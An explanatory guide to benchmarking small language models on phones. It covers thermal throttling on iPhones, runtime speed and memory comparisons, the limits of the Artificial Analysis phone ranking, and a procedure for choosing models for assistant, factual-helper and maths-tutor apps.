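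The App Store version of Pipette avoids the third step but checks the temperature less precisely. It estimates the chip's temperature, while the version behind the published results reads it directly. Liquid AI calibrated the estimate against the real temperature, but warns that results can differ. If the estimate is too low, the test starts with the chip still warm, and the chip may slow down sooner. The App Store version is probably good enough for comparing two models on one phone, since both go through the same check. The source version is better for checking a published figure.

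Even a careful repeat will rarely give exactly the same time. Suppose the times in both tests have a standard deviation of 5% of the mean. With five repetitions per test, each mean has a standard error of 5% ÷ √5, or 2.2%, and the difference between the two means has a standard error of 3.2%. A gap of more than about twice that probably isn't due to chance. For LFM2.5-2.6B, which took 8.0 seconds at launch, that is about half a second. A larger gap could come from the cooling, the software, the individual phone or the older test harness that Liquid AI used at launch, which the instructions don't cover.

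These steps repeat only the phone measurements, so they can neither confirm nor contradict a model's average score.

### How quickly the phone slows down

Pipette lets the phone cool before every repetition. In June 2026 the app developer Daisuke Majima, in *iPhone on-device LLM*, instead had an iPhone 17 Pro generate text almost continuously for ten minutes, using Google's Gemma 4 E2B at about 4 bits per weight.

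Majima tried three runtimes. Apple's MLX and Google's LiteRT-LM used the phone's graphics processor. CoreML-LLM, which he wrote, used the Neural Engine, a part of Apple's chip designed for neural networks. The speeds below are in tokens per second.

| Runtime | Processor | Starting speed | Speed after ten minutes | Time to lose 10% | Time to lose 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLX | Graphics | 48 | 18 | 5 s | 35 s |
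| LiteRT-LM | Graphics | 56 | 27 | 13 s | 40 s |
| CoreML-LLM | Neural Engine | 33 | 22 | 93 s | 390 s |

MLX started out 45% faster than CoreML-LLM and ended up slower. LiteRT-LM stayed ahead, but its lead over CoreML-LLM shrank from 70% to 23%.

Majima's explanation is that the graphics processor uses more power and so heats the phone faster. iOS doesn't report the power used by each part of the chip, so he ran the same model on a Mac with an M4 Max chip. The chip drew 24.7 watts with MLX, 24.5 watts with llama.cpp on the graphics processor, and 12.7 watts with the Neural Engine. He didn't include llama.cpp in the ten-minute test, but it would probably heat an iPhone about as much as MLX does, since the two drew nearly the same power on the Mac.

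Some details of the test affect the comparison. The starting speeds come from a single answer of about 128 tokens on a cold phone, while the later ones come from a loop of repeated prompts, which lowers them slightly. LiteRT-LM began its long run on a phone that was already a little warm. CoreML-LLM lets the model look back only at recent text, which Majima says is part of the reason its speed stays steady. The Neural Engine's lower power use may therefore not account for the whole difference.

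*LLM Inference at the Edge* found the same pattern on an older phone, the iPhone 16 Pro. The phone wrote the same 819-token essay 20 times with Qwen 2.5 1.5B and MLX, pausing for one second between runs. Its speed peaked at 40.5 tokens per second. It averaged about 25 from the third run onward, which began less than a minute into the test, and finally settled at 23.7. The final speed was 58% of the peak, compared with 38% in Majima's MLX test, so the size of the drop is still very uncertain. The 20 essays totaled about 16,400 tokens, as many as fit in the benchmark's 16K context, and writing them used 5% of the battery.

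### What this does to the one-minute limit

Artificial Analysis bases its one-minute scores on the writing speed that Liquid AI measures over 100 tokens. Writing 100 tokens takes about two seconds at 55 tokens per second and seven seconds at 14, so Artificial Analysis applies a speed measured over a few seconds to a whole minute.

Majima's figures allow a rough estimate of the error on a phone without a cooler. At its starting speed of 48 tokens per second, MLX would write 2,880 tokens in a minute. He reports that its speed fell by 10% after 5 seconds, by 25% after 35 seconds and by at least half after about a minute. If it fell steadily between those points, MLX averaged about 75% of its starting speed and would write about 2,170 tokens. The same method gives LiteRT-LM about 2,640 tokens instead of 3,360. CoreML-LLM would lose about 3% of its 1,980 tokens.

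So a runtime on the graphics processor might generate a fifth to a quarter fewer tokens in one minute. For Nanbeige4.2-3B, that would lower the benchmark's one-minute limit from about 850 tokens to around 650. These numbers come from one developer's test of one model, in runtimes that the benchmark doesn't use, and heavier models may heat the phone faster. They show that the published one-minute scores are probably too high for a phone in someone's hand, but they can't be used to correct any particular model's score. The loss in points would depend on how many of a model's answers end between the old limit and the new one, so models that write short answers would lose the least.

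Throttling matters more for long answers. At a steady 55 tokens per second, a phone fills a 16K context in five minutes. If the phone slowed down as Majima's did with MLX or LiteRT-LM, filling the context would take 10 to 12 minutes.

Pipette's standard tests can't measure this because they stop after 100 or 256 tokens. An app developer who wants a realistic limit could let the model generate text for a full minute on a phone without a cooler and count the tokens.

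### How much depends on the runtime

Majima also compared short answers in four runtimes, again on an iPhone 17 Pro. Majima, in *On-device LLM on iPhone*, gives the median of three runs from a cold start for two models, both at about 4 bits per weight:

| Runtime | Gemma 4 E2B, tokens per second | Qwen 3.5 2B, tokens per second | Gemma 4 E2B, peak memory | Qwen 3.5 2B, peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
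| LiteRT-LM | 55.4 | – | 641 MB | – |
| MLX | 47.5 | 61.2 | 2,900 MB | 1,279 MB |
| llama.cpp | 37.8 | 39.1 | 3,156 MB | 1,479 MB |
| CoreML-LLM | 33.4 | 27.9 | 1,187 MB | 241 MB |

LiteRT-LM has no figures for Qwen 3.5 2B because it ran only Gemma models.

Qwen 3.5 2B generated text 57% faster in MLX than in llama.cpp, while Gemma 4 E2B gained only 26% from the same change. The two models are almost equally fast in llama.cpp, but Qwen is clearly faster in MLX and Gemma is faster in CoreML-LLM. A small difference in speed between two models in the benchmark may therefore disappear or reverse in an app that uses another runtime.

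The bandwidth formula suggests that llama.cpp has room to improve on Qwen 3.5 2B. Two billion weights at 4.9 bits each take up 1.2 GB, and the iPhone's memory can deliver that about 62 times a second, which limits the speed to about 62 tokens per second. llama.cpp reached 39, or 63% of the limit. MLX came very close to the limit, but no runtime uses all the available bandwidth, so its file is probably somewhat smaller than 1.2 GB. Majima doesn't give the llama.cpp version he used, and a newer one may have narrowed the gap.

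The memory figures are harder to interpret. Gemma 4 E2B used 641 MB in LiteRT-LM and almost five times as much in llama.cpp. Two billion weights at 4 bits need 1 GB, so the 241 MB that CoreML-LLM used for Qwen 3.5 2B can't include all the weights. Majima says his software splits the weights and the KV cache into chunks for the Neural Engine. Some of that data may be in memory that the counter doesn't cover, or in storage until the chip needs it. LiteRT-LM's low figure may have a similar explanation.

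A low reading can still be useful. If iOS counts memory the same way when it enforces an app's limit, the app has more room for everything else. A developer who saw only the llama.cpp figure might wrongly decide that Gemma 4 E2B needs too much memory.

Changing the runtime usually means changing the model file too. LiteRT-LM loads a version of Gemma that Google trained to work at 4 bits, and MLX has its own 4-bit format. The Artificial Analysis scores apply to GGUF files in llama.cpp, so pairing one of those scores with Majima's MLX speed would describe a combination nobody has tested. To extend the ranking to another runtime, Artificial Analysis would have to score the new files as well as time them. It plans to add results from more runtimes.

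### What the ranking leaves out

The ranking has no results from the Neural Engine or similar neural processing units (NPUs) in Android phones. According to Liquid AI, software for these processors needs separate support for each type of model, and at launch none of it covered enough of the models for a consistent comparison. That is a fair reason to leave NPUs out, but it means the benchmark can't help a developer who cares most about battery life or speed over several minutes, where Majima's results favour the Neural Engine.

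Apple's own model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, is also missing, although many iPhone 17 Pro owners may already have it. Apple says it has 20 billion weights and uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists it as available on the iPhone 17 Pro from autumn 2026, with support for images and speech as well as text.

Apple's model would be hard to include in the benchmark. Artificial Analysis scores GGUF files, whereas Apple supplies its model through the operating system. The model's 20 billion weights would take up 10 GB at 4 bits each, which is more than the entry rule allows, though Apple designed it to keep much less in working memory.

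Pipette's app can run Apple's on-device text model and measure its writing speed, total time and answer quality, but not its prefill speed or peak memory. Liquid AI has not yet published results for Apple's model. Even without the memory figure, they would help developers decide whether to add a 2 GB model to an app when the phone already comes with one.

### Why the iPhone and Galaxy results don't compare chips

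The benchmark's launch ranking compares models on a single phone, the iPhone 17 Pro, and the launch announcement is about which model to run on it. *Artificial Analysis launches independent AI benchmarks for mobile chips* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes that announcement but misreads the benchmark as a public leaderboard that buyers can use to compare Apple, Qualcomm and Samsung chips.

Pipette has results for a second phone, Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra, but the models run on its main processor rather than on the graphics processor, as they do on the iPhone. Liquid AI left out the Galaxy's graphics processor because none of the available software for it was consistently faster than the main processor across the models. Liquid AI tests the Galaxy with a command-line program instead of an app, and turns flash attention off because it is slower on that phone. It chose the number of processor threads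 to limit throttling during long runs.

The choice of processor makes a large difference even on a single chip. In *I Tested On-Device AI on Android and iPhone*, Sha ran Gemma 4 E2B with LiteRT-LM on four phones, using 256-token prompts and answers. One was an iPhone Air, which has the same A19 Pro chip as the iPhone 17 Pro but one fewer graphics core.

| Chip | Phone | Processor used | Seconds to first token | Tokens per second |
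|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro | iPhone Air | Graphics | 0.10 | 51.28 |
| Apple A19 Pro | iPhone Air | Main | 0.38 | 36.99 |
| Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | Galaxy S26 Ultra | Graphics | 0.13 | 48.55 |
| Dimensity 9500 | Vivo X300 Pro | Graphics | 0.29 | 16.45 |
| Tensor G5 | Pixel 10 Pro Fold | Main | 1.65 | 10.42 |

The A19 Pro generated text 39% faster on its graphics processor than on its main processor, and produced the first token in just over a quarter of the time. Two identical iPhones would therefore show very different speeds if only one used its graphics processor. When the iPhone Air and the Galaxy S26 Ultra both used their graphics processors, the iPhone generated text only 5.6% faster than the Galaxy.

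Sha's test is a much better comparison of the two phones than Pipette's, but it still measures software along with hardware. The Dimensity 9500 generated text at about a third of the Snapdragon's speed, even though its maker, MediaTek, advertises it for AI. Sha blames poor software support for most of the weak Android results. None of the Android phones used its NPU, and Google's app offered only the main processor on Google's own Pixel.

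The Galaxy S26 Ultra in Sha's test has a Qualcomm chip. If the phone in Liquid AI's test has the same chip, the launch data include no Samsung-designed chip.

### How MLPerf Mobile differs

To compare phones, a test must run the same models on different devices. MLPerf Mobile, from the industry consortium MLCommons, does this. Version 6.0, released in June 2026, added language model tests to an app that people can run on their own phones.

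The app uses three models from Meta: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They answer questions from TinyMMLU, a shortened test of general knowledge, and follow instructions from IFEval, where a program can check the responses much as it does for IFBench. The app measures both speed and accuracy on the phone. This is an advantage over Artificial Analysis, which assumes that a model would score the same on the phone as in separate quality tests.

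In other ways MLPerf Mobile is less useful for choosing a model. Its language tests cover three Llama models, so readers can learn little from them about the 41 builds that Artificial Analysis scored. The tests also run only on Android, so readers can't use them to check Liquid AI's iPhone times.

The comparison between phones isn't completely even. By default the tests use the main processor, but Llama 3.1 8B can also use the NPU on phones with the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. A phone with that chip could score higher than another phone on this model because MLCommons supports its NPU and not the other phone's. The two smaller models run on the main processor on every phone, so their results are easier to compare. MLCommons plans to support acceleration on more devices.

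### What to expect from the iPhone 18 Pro

Apple announced the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, about two weeks after the ranking came out. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' live results page still listed only the iPhone 17 Pro, so the evidence about the newer phone comes from Apple's claims and a public demonstration.

According to MacRumors (2026), Apple claims that the new A20 Pro chip has up to 40% faster graphics and 50% more memory bandwidth than the A19 Pro. Apple also says that new chip packaging and a redesigned cooling system improve sustained performance by up to 40%. These changes could reduce the slowdown that Majima measured.

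The Russian news report *«Новый чип A20 Pro — это просто зверь»* (Dexter, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Adrien Grondin ran the 1-bit model Bonsai-27B on an iPhone 18 Pro. According to the report, the model generated text about twice as fast as on an iPhone 17 Pro. The report doesn't give the speed in tokens per second, the phones' temperature, the length of the prompt or the software versions.

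Faster memory alone can't explain a doubling in speed. Dexter gives the new phone's bandwidth as 115.2 GB per second, 1.5 times the 76.8 calculated for the iPhone 17 Pro. If bandwidth had limited the model on both phones, its speed could have risen by only about half. Perhaps the older chip spent much of its time unpacking the 1-bit weights, so the faster graphics also helped. The older phone may also have been warmer, or the two may have used different software. InternetUA's *iPhone 18 Pro вдвічі швидший за iPhone 17 Pro у локальному ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the same demonstration, attributes part of the gain to the new Neural Engine, but neither report says whether the app used it.

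For the models in the ranking, Apple's figures suggest a smaller improvement. If writing became 50% faster and reading the prompt 40% faster, Nanbeige4.2-3B would finish the standard request in about 14 seconds instead of 21.4, and LFM2.5-2.6B in about 5.5 instead of 8.0. Nanbeige4.2-3B could then write about 1,260 tokens in a minute, still far too few for most of its longer answers. These estimates are optimistic because they assume the software takes full advantage of the new chip.

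The new phone is unlikely to run much larger models, because it has the same 12 GB of memory. InternetUA reports that a newer 2-bit version of Bonsai was too big to run comfortably on it.

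## Choosing a model from the results

At launch, six models were on the Pareto frontier for speed and quality on the iPhone 17 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis:

| Model | Average score | Time for the standard request |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-230M | 27 | 0.9 s |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 45 | 2.9 s |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | 5.7 s |
| Ling 3.0 Tiny | 59 | 5.7 s |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 8.0 s |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 21.4 s |

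The first steps down the table add many points for little extra time. Going from LFM2.5-230M to MiniCPM5-1B adds 18 points and takes two more seconds. The last step, from LFM2.5-2.6B to Nanbeige4.2-3B, adds less than one point and takes 13.4 more seconds.

The table doesn't show that last gain because the scores of Nanbeige4.2-3B and LFM2.5-2.6B both round to 63. Nanbeige4.2-3B is the slower of the two, so it can be on the frontier only if its exact score is higher. By the same reasoning, LFM2.5-8B-A1B must have been slightly faster than Ling 3.0 Tiny.

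The frontier doesn't account for memory. It is also based on the average score, so it can leave out the best model for a particular task. Liquid AI compared MiniCPM5-1B with its own LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct, which is not on the frontier. With a 2,048-token prompt on the iPhone, LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct took 4.12 seconds and MiniCPM5-1B took 3.47. But LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct scored 9 points higher on MATH-500 in Liquid AI's separate quality tests, so it may be the better choice for a small mathematics app.

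### How large a lead has to be

A different set of similar questions would have given each model a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the size of this variation:

Standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

LFM2.5-2.6B scored 59% on the 294 prompts of IFBench, so the standard error of its score is √(0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 294), or 2.9 points. For the leading models, the same method gives standard errors of about 3.3 points on GPQA Diamond, 1.7 on BFCL, 0.9 on MATH-500 and less than half a point on AA-Omniscience. Most of these estimates are slightly too high, because the formula treats each question as right or wrong, while a model with five attempts can receive partial credit.

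The standard error of the average score is about one point, calculated by taking the square root of the sum of the five squared errors and dividing by five. The difference between two models' average scores has a standard error of up to 1.4 points, and probably less, because both models answered the same questions.

A one-point lead is therefore too small to decide between models, but a lead of three points or more is unlikely to be due to the selection of questions. The top two models under the one-minute limit, LFM2.5-8B-A1B with 47 and LFM2-2.6B-Exp with 45, are too close to tell which is better, as were the top four at launch.

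### A procedure for choosing

1. **Fix the memory the app can spare.** Compare it with a model's measured peak memory, not its file size, and allow for a larger KV cache if the app needs more than a 4K context. Pipette's dashboard can hide models that exceed a chosen memory use or response time.
2. **Fix the longest acceptable wait.** Someone holding the phone may accept ten seconds for a command and a minute for a difficult question.
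3. **Estimate the length of the answer, with reasoning on and off.** Not every model offers both settings. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B*, the model's description page, states that the model always reasons before it answers. Nanbeige4.2-3B also reasons by default, but developers can turn this off. The wait is then roughly:

   Seconds = prompt tokens ÷ reading speed + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ writing speed

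4. **Pick the test closest to the task,** and compare the remaining models on that test before looking at the average.
5. **Try the best two or three models on real examples from the app.** Use the same build and runtime that the app will use, on a phone without a cooler.

The third step guards against the most common mistake, mistaking the time for the standard request for the time for a full answer. If LFM2.5-2.6B uses 2,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer, generating those tokens alone takes 44 to 63 seconds.

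In the fourth step, two models with similar speed and memory use can turn out to differ considerably in quality. Liquid AI found that Granite-4.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B-Instruct-2512 differed by only 2.4% in writing speed and 1.2% in peak memory on a MacBook. In the quality tests, Granite led by 7.3 points on IFBench and Ministral led by 14.0 points on GPQA Diamond.

For the trial in the last step, each model should run with its developer's recommended settings. These can differ widely. Liquid AI recommends a temperature of 0.1 for LFM2.5-2.6B, while *Nanbeige4.2-3B* recommends 1.0 for tasks that use tools.

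A small trial can show which of two models is better only if the difference is large. The simplest method is to count only the examples on which one model succeeds and the other fails. Suppose there are 12 of these. If the models were equally good, a split of 10 to 2 or wider would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and 9 to 3 or wider about 15% of the time. A 10 to 2 split is therefore fairly good evidence that one model is better, but a 9 to 3 split is weak enough that more examples should be tested.

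### An assistant that calls phone functions

Suppose an app has 3 GB of memory available for a model, and its user will wait ten seconds for it to set an alarm or send a message. The prompt, including descriptions of the available functions, is about 1,000 tokens long, and the function call is about 50.

BFCL is the closest test, but the app doesn't have enough memory for the two models with the best published scores. Qwen3.5 9B (77%) needs 6.9 GB and Nanbeige4.2-3B (76%) needs 4.0 GB. The two mixture-of-experts models on the frontier are also too large.

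LFM2.5-2.6B fits, and Liquid AI recommends it for using tools. In ten seconds it can read the prompt and write about 320 to 350 tokens, which have to cover both its reasoning and the tool call. LFM2-2.6B-Exp is about the same size and does better when time is short, scoring 45 points against 38 under the one-minute limit. It is therefore the first model to try for the launch, with LFM2.5-2.6B second, even though LFM2.5-2.6B places higher in the 16K ranking.

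The one-minute scores average all five tests, so the trial has to show which model is better at calling functions. It should include requests that lack a necessary detail, because the benchmark has none.

For an assistant that sorts a calendar while its user does something else, Nanbeige4.2-3B becomes the first model to try if the phone has 5 GB to spare and the user can wait five minutes, which is enough time for it to write about 4,200 tokens. With reasoning turned off, it could also handle the short command in about seven seconds. But its 76% on BFCL comes from runs with reasoning, so the developer would have to test the faster setting separately.

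### A factual helper that must not invent answers

The relevant score here is non-hallucination. LFM2.5-2.6B scored 79% at launch, compared with 33% for Nanbeige4.2-3B. A score of 79% does not mean that 79% of the model's answers are reliable.

In Liquid AI's own run on the 600 public AA-Omniscience questions, LFM2.5-2.6B answered about 8% correctly. If the phone build does the same, it would get 80 out of 1,000 questions right. It would answer 21% of the other 920 incorrectly, or about 193. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about seven in ten of its roughly 273 answers would be wrong.

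These questions are meant for experts, and the model would do better on easy ones. But an app that must not invent facts shouldn't let any of these models answer from memory. Liquid AI itself advises against using LFM2.5-2.6B for tasks that need a lot of knowledge, but recommends it for retrieval-augmented generation, in which the app finds relevant text and the model answers from it.

The choice is therefore LFM2.5-2.6B, used with a trusted text stored on the phone, such as a first-aid manual. None of the five tests measures whether a model keeps to a text it is given, so a trial should include questions that the manual doesn't answer, to check whether the model reports that the answer is missing.

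A strict time limit matters less for this app than it does in the one-minute ranking, because the app can tell the user that it found nothing if the model doesn't finish its answer. If that happens too often, LFM2-2.6B-Exp is worth trying, provided its non-hallucination score is also high.

### A mathematics tutor whose user will wait

MATH-500 is the closest test. Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 96% and LFM2.5-2.6B more than 90%, both with a 16K context. The best model depends on how patient the user is:

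| Longest wait | Model to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | LFM2.5-8B-A1B | Highest average under this limit, if the app can spare about 6 GB |
| 5 minutes | LFM2.5-2.6B | Can write 9,600 to 13,500 tokens, against 4,200 for Nanbeige4.2-3B |
| 20 minutes | Nanbeige4.2-3B | Can fill the 16K context used for its score of 96% |
| 25 minutes | Ling 3.0 Tiny | Highest average with a 64K context, if the memory is available |

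Ling 3.0 Tiny is a candidate for users who can accept the longest wait, because it is fast. It completes the standard request in 5.7 seconds, so it writes at least 45 tokens per second and could produce 64K tokens in about 24 minutes. All these token counts assume that the phone maintains the speed measured in the laboratory. A warm phone would write fewer tokens in the same time.

LFM2.5-2.6B is the sensible choice for most pupils. Its score on school competition problems is already high, and five minutes is a long time to wait for homework help. Nanbeige4.2-3B makes more sense for hard problems. Its developers report that the uncompressed model scores 82.8% on problems from the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. However, they allow answers of up to 131,072 tokens, which would take the iPhone more than two and a half hours to generate.

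MATH-500 grades only the final answer, but a tutor also has to explain the solution. A useful trial would be to give each model a pupil's faulty solution and check whether it finds the mistake.

### Models released since August

LFM3-1.7B, which Liquid AI released on 27 October, changes the first two choices. According to Rozier's guide, it scored 69 points in the phone ranking, six more than the models that led at launch. That gap is too large to be explained by the selection of questions.

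Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) gives the size of LFM3-1.7B as about 1 GB at 4 bits. At that size, the phone's memory bandwidth would limit it to about 73 tokens per second. Liquid AI's launch models took 1.4 to 1.9 times their minimum writing time to finish the standard request, so LFM3-1.7B should need roughly five to seven seconds. If so, it is faster and better than LFM2.5-2.6B and Nanbeige4.2-3B, and they no longer belong on the frontier.

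MiniCPM5-2B came out on 8 September. The Chinese technology site 智东西's *2B参数！国产“小钢炮”模型开源，打赢12B谷歌Gemma 4* (2026) reports that it ranked first among open models with fewer than 4 billion weights on Artificial Analysis' general index. Liquid AI tested it alongside LFM3-1.7B and two of the launch models, with these results in percent:

| Test | LFM3-1.7B | MiniCPM5-2B | LFM2.5-2.6B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
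| BFCL (version 4) | 71 | 63 | 56 | 63 |
| IFBench | 73 | 62 | 60 | 49 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63 | 65 | 58 | 80 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy (public questions) | 7 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination (public questions) | 93 | 84 | 54 | 53 |

These scores come from outside the phone benchmark, and Liquid AI has an interest in high scores in the first column. But it has no similar reason to inflate the scores of MiniCPM5-2B, which clearly beats LFM2.5-2.6B on BFCL, GPQA Diamond and non-hallucination.

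For both the phone assistant and the factual helper, LFM3-1.7B is now the first model to try and MiniCPM5-2B the second. The factual helper should still work from a supplied text because, going by the table, about half of LFM3-1.7B's definite answers from memory would be wrong.

There is less reason to change the mathematics tutor's model, because Liquid AI's table has no mathematics test. LFM3-1.7B is worth including in that trial, but a higher average alone doesn't show that it is better than Nanbeige4.2-3B at hard problems. Nanbeige's developers also plan to release a successor, Nanbeige4.5, before the end of 2026.

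MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a larger model from the makers of MiniCPM5-2B, is a poor fit for the phone. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights. At 4.9 bits each, the weights take up 9.2 GB, which is more than the entry rule allows. A 4-bit build would need 7.5 GB and might qualify, but it would exceed the limit of about 6.4 GB that one developer found for iPhone apps.

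The general index is also a poor way to compare these two models, because their scores must come from different versions of it. The 15B model scored 11 in December, which was the highest score of any open model that uses fewer than 4 billion weights per token. But MiniCPM5-2B, which is also in that group, had scored 23 in September.

### Why scores from model cards mislead

Another common mistake is to combine the phone's timings with a score from a model card, the description a developer publishes with a model. Nanbeige4.2-3B's card lists GPQA Diamond scores of 87.4% for the uncompressed model and 81.7% for Qwen3.5 9B. In the phone benchmark, Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 67% and Qwen3.5 9B (Non-reasoning) scored 79%. A reader who relied on the card would pick Nanbeige4.2-3B for science questions, even though its phone build scored lower than Qwen3.5 9B's.

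Compression may not be the main cause of Nanbeige4.2-3B's 20-point gap. The model card allows answers eight times as long as the benchmark's 16K context. Raising the context to 64K added two points to the model's average score. If the entire gain came from GPQA Diamond, it would add about ten points there, half the gap. The rest could come from compression, different prompts or answers that need more than 64K.

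There is no standard amount to subtract from the score on a model's card to estimate its score in the phone benchmark. LFM2.5-2.6B, for example, scores 59% on IFBench in both.

Scores for the same model can differ even between two tables from the same company. Liquid AI listed Qwen3.5 9B's non-hallucination score on the public AA-Omniscience questions as 9% on the card for LFM2.5-2.6B and as 53% when it introduced LFM3. A different reasoning setting might explain the gap. It is safest to compare models only within one table, and to use the phone benchmark for the final shortlist.

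### Checking the licence

A model that anyone can download may still have conditions on commercial use. Liquid AI releases LFM2-2.6B-Exp and LFM3-1.7B under its own LFM Open License v1.0, according to its *LFM2-2.6B-Exp* and *LFM3-1.7B-GGUF*. The software directory TrustList's *LFM3-1.7B* (2026) advises businesses to read the licence's commercial terms before deploying the model. LFM2.5-2.6B, from the generation between these two, probably has the same licence, but developers should confirm this.

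The hosting site Featherless lists the previous version of Nanbeige, *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. Nanbeige4.2-3B may have a different licence, so developers should check that version's files. The original licence terms also apply to GGUF conversions made by volunteers.
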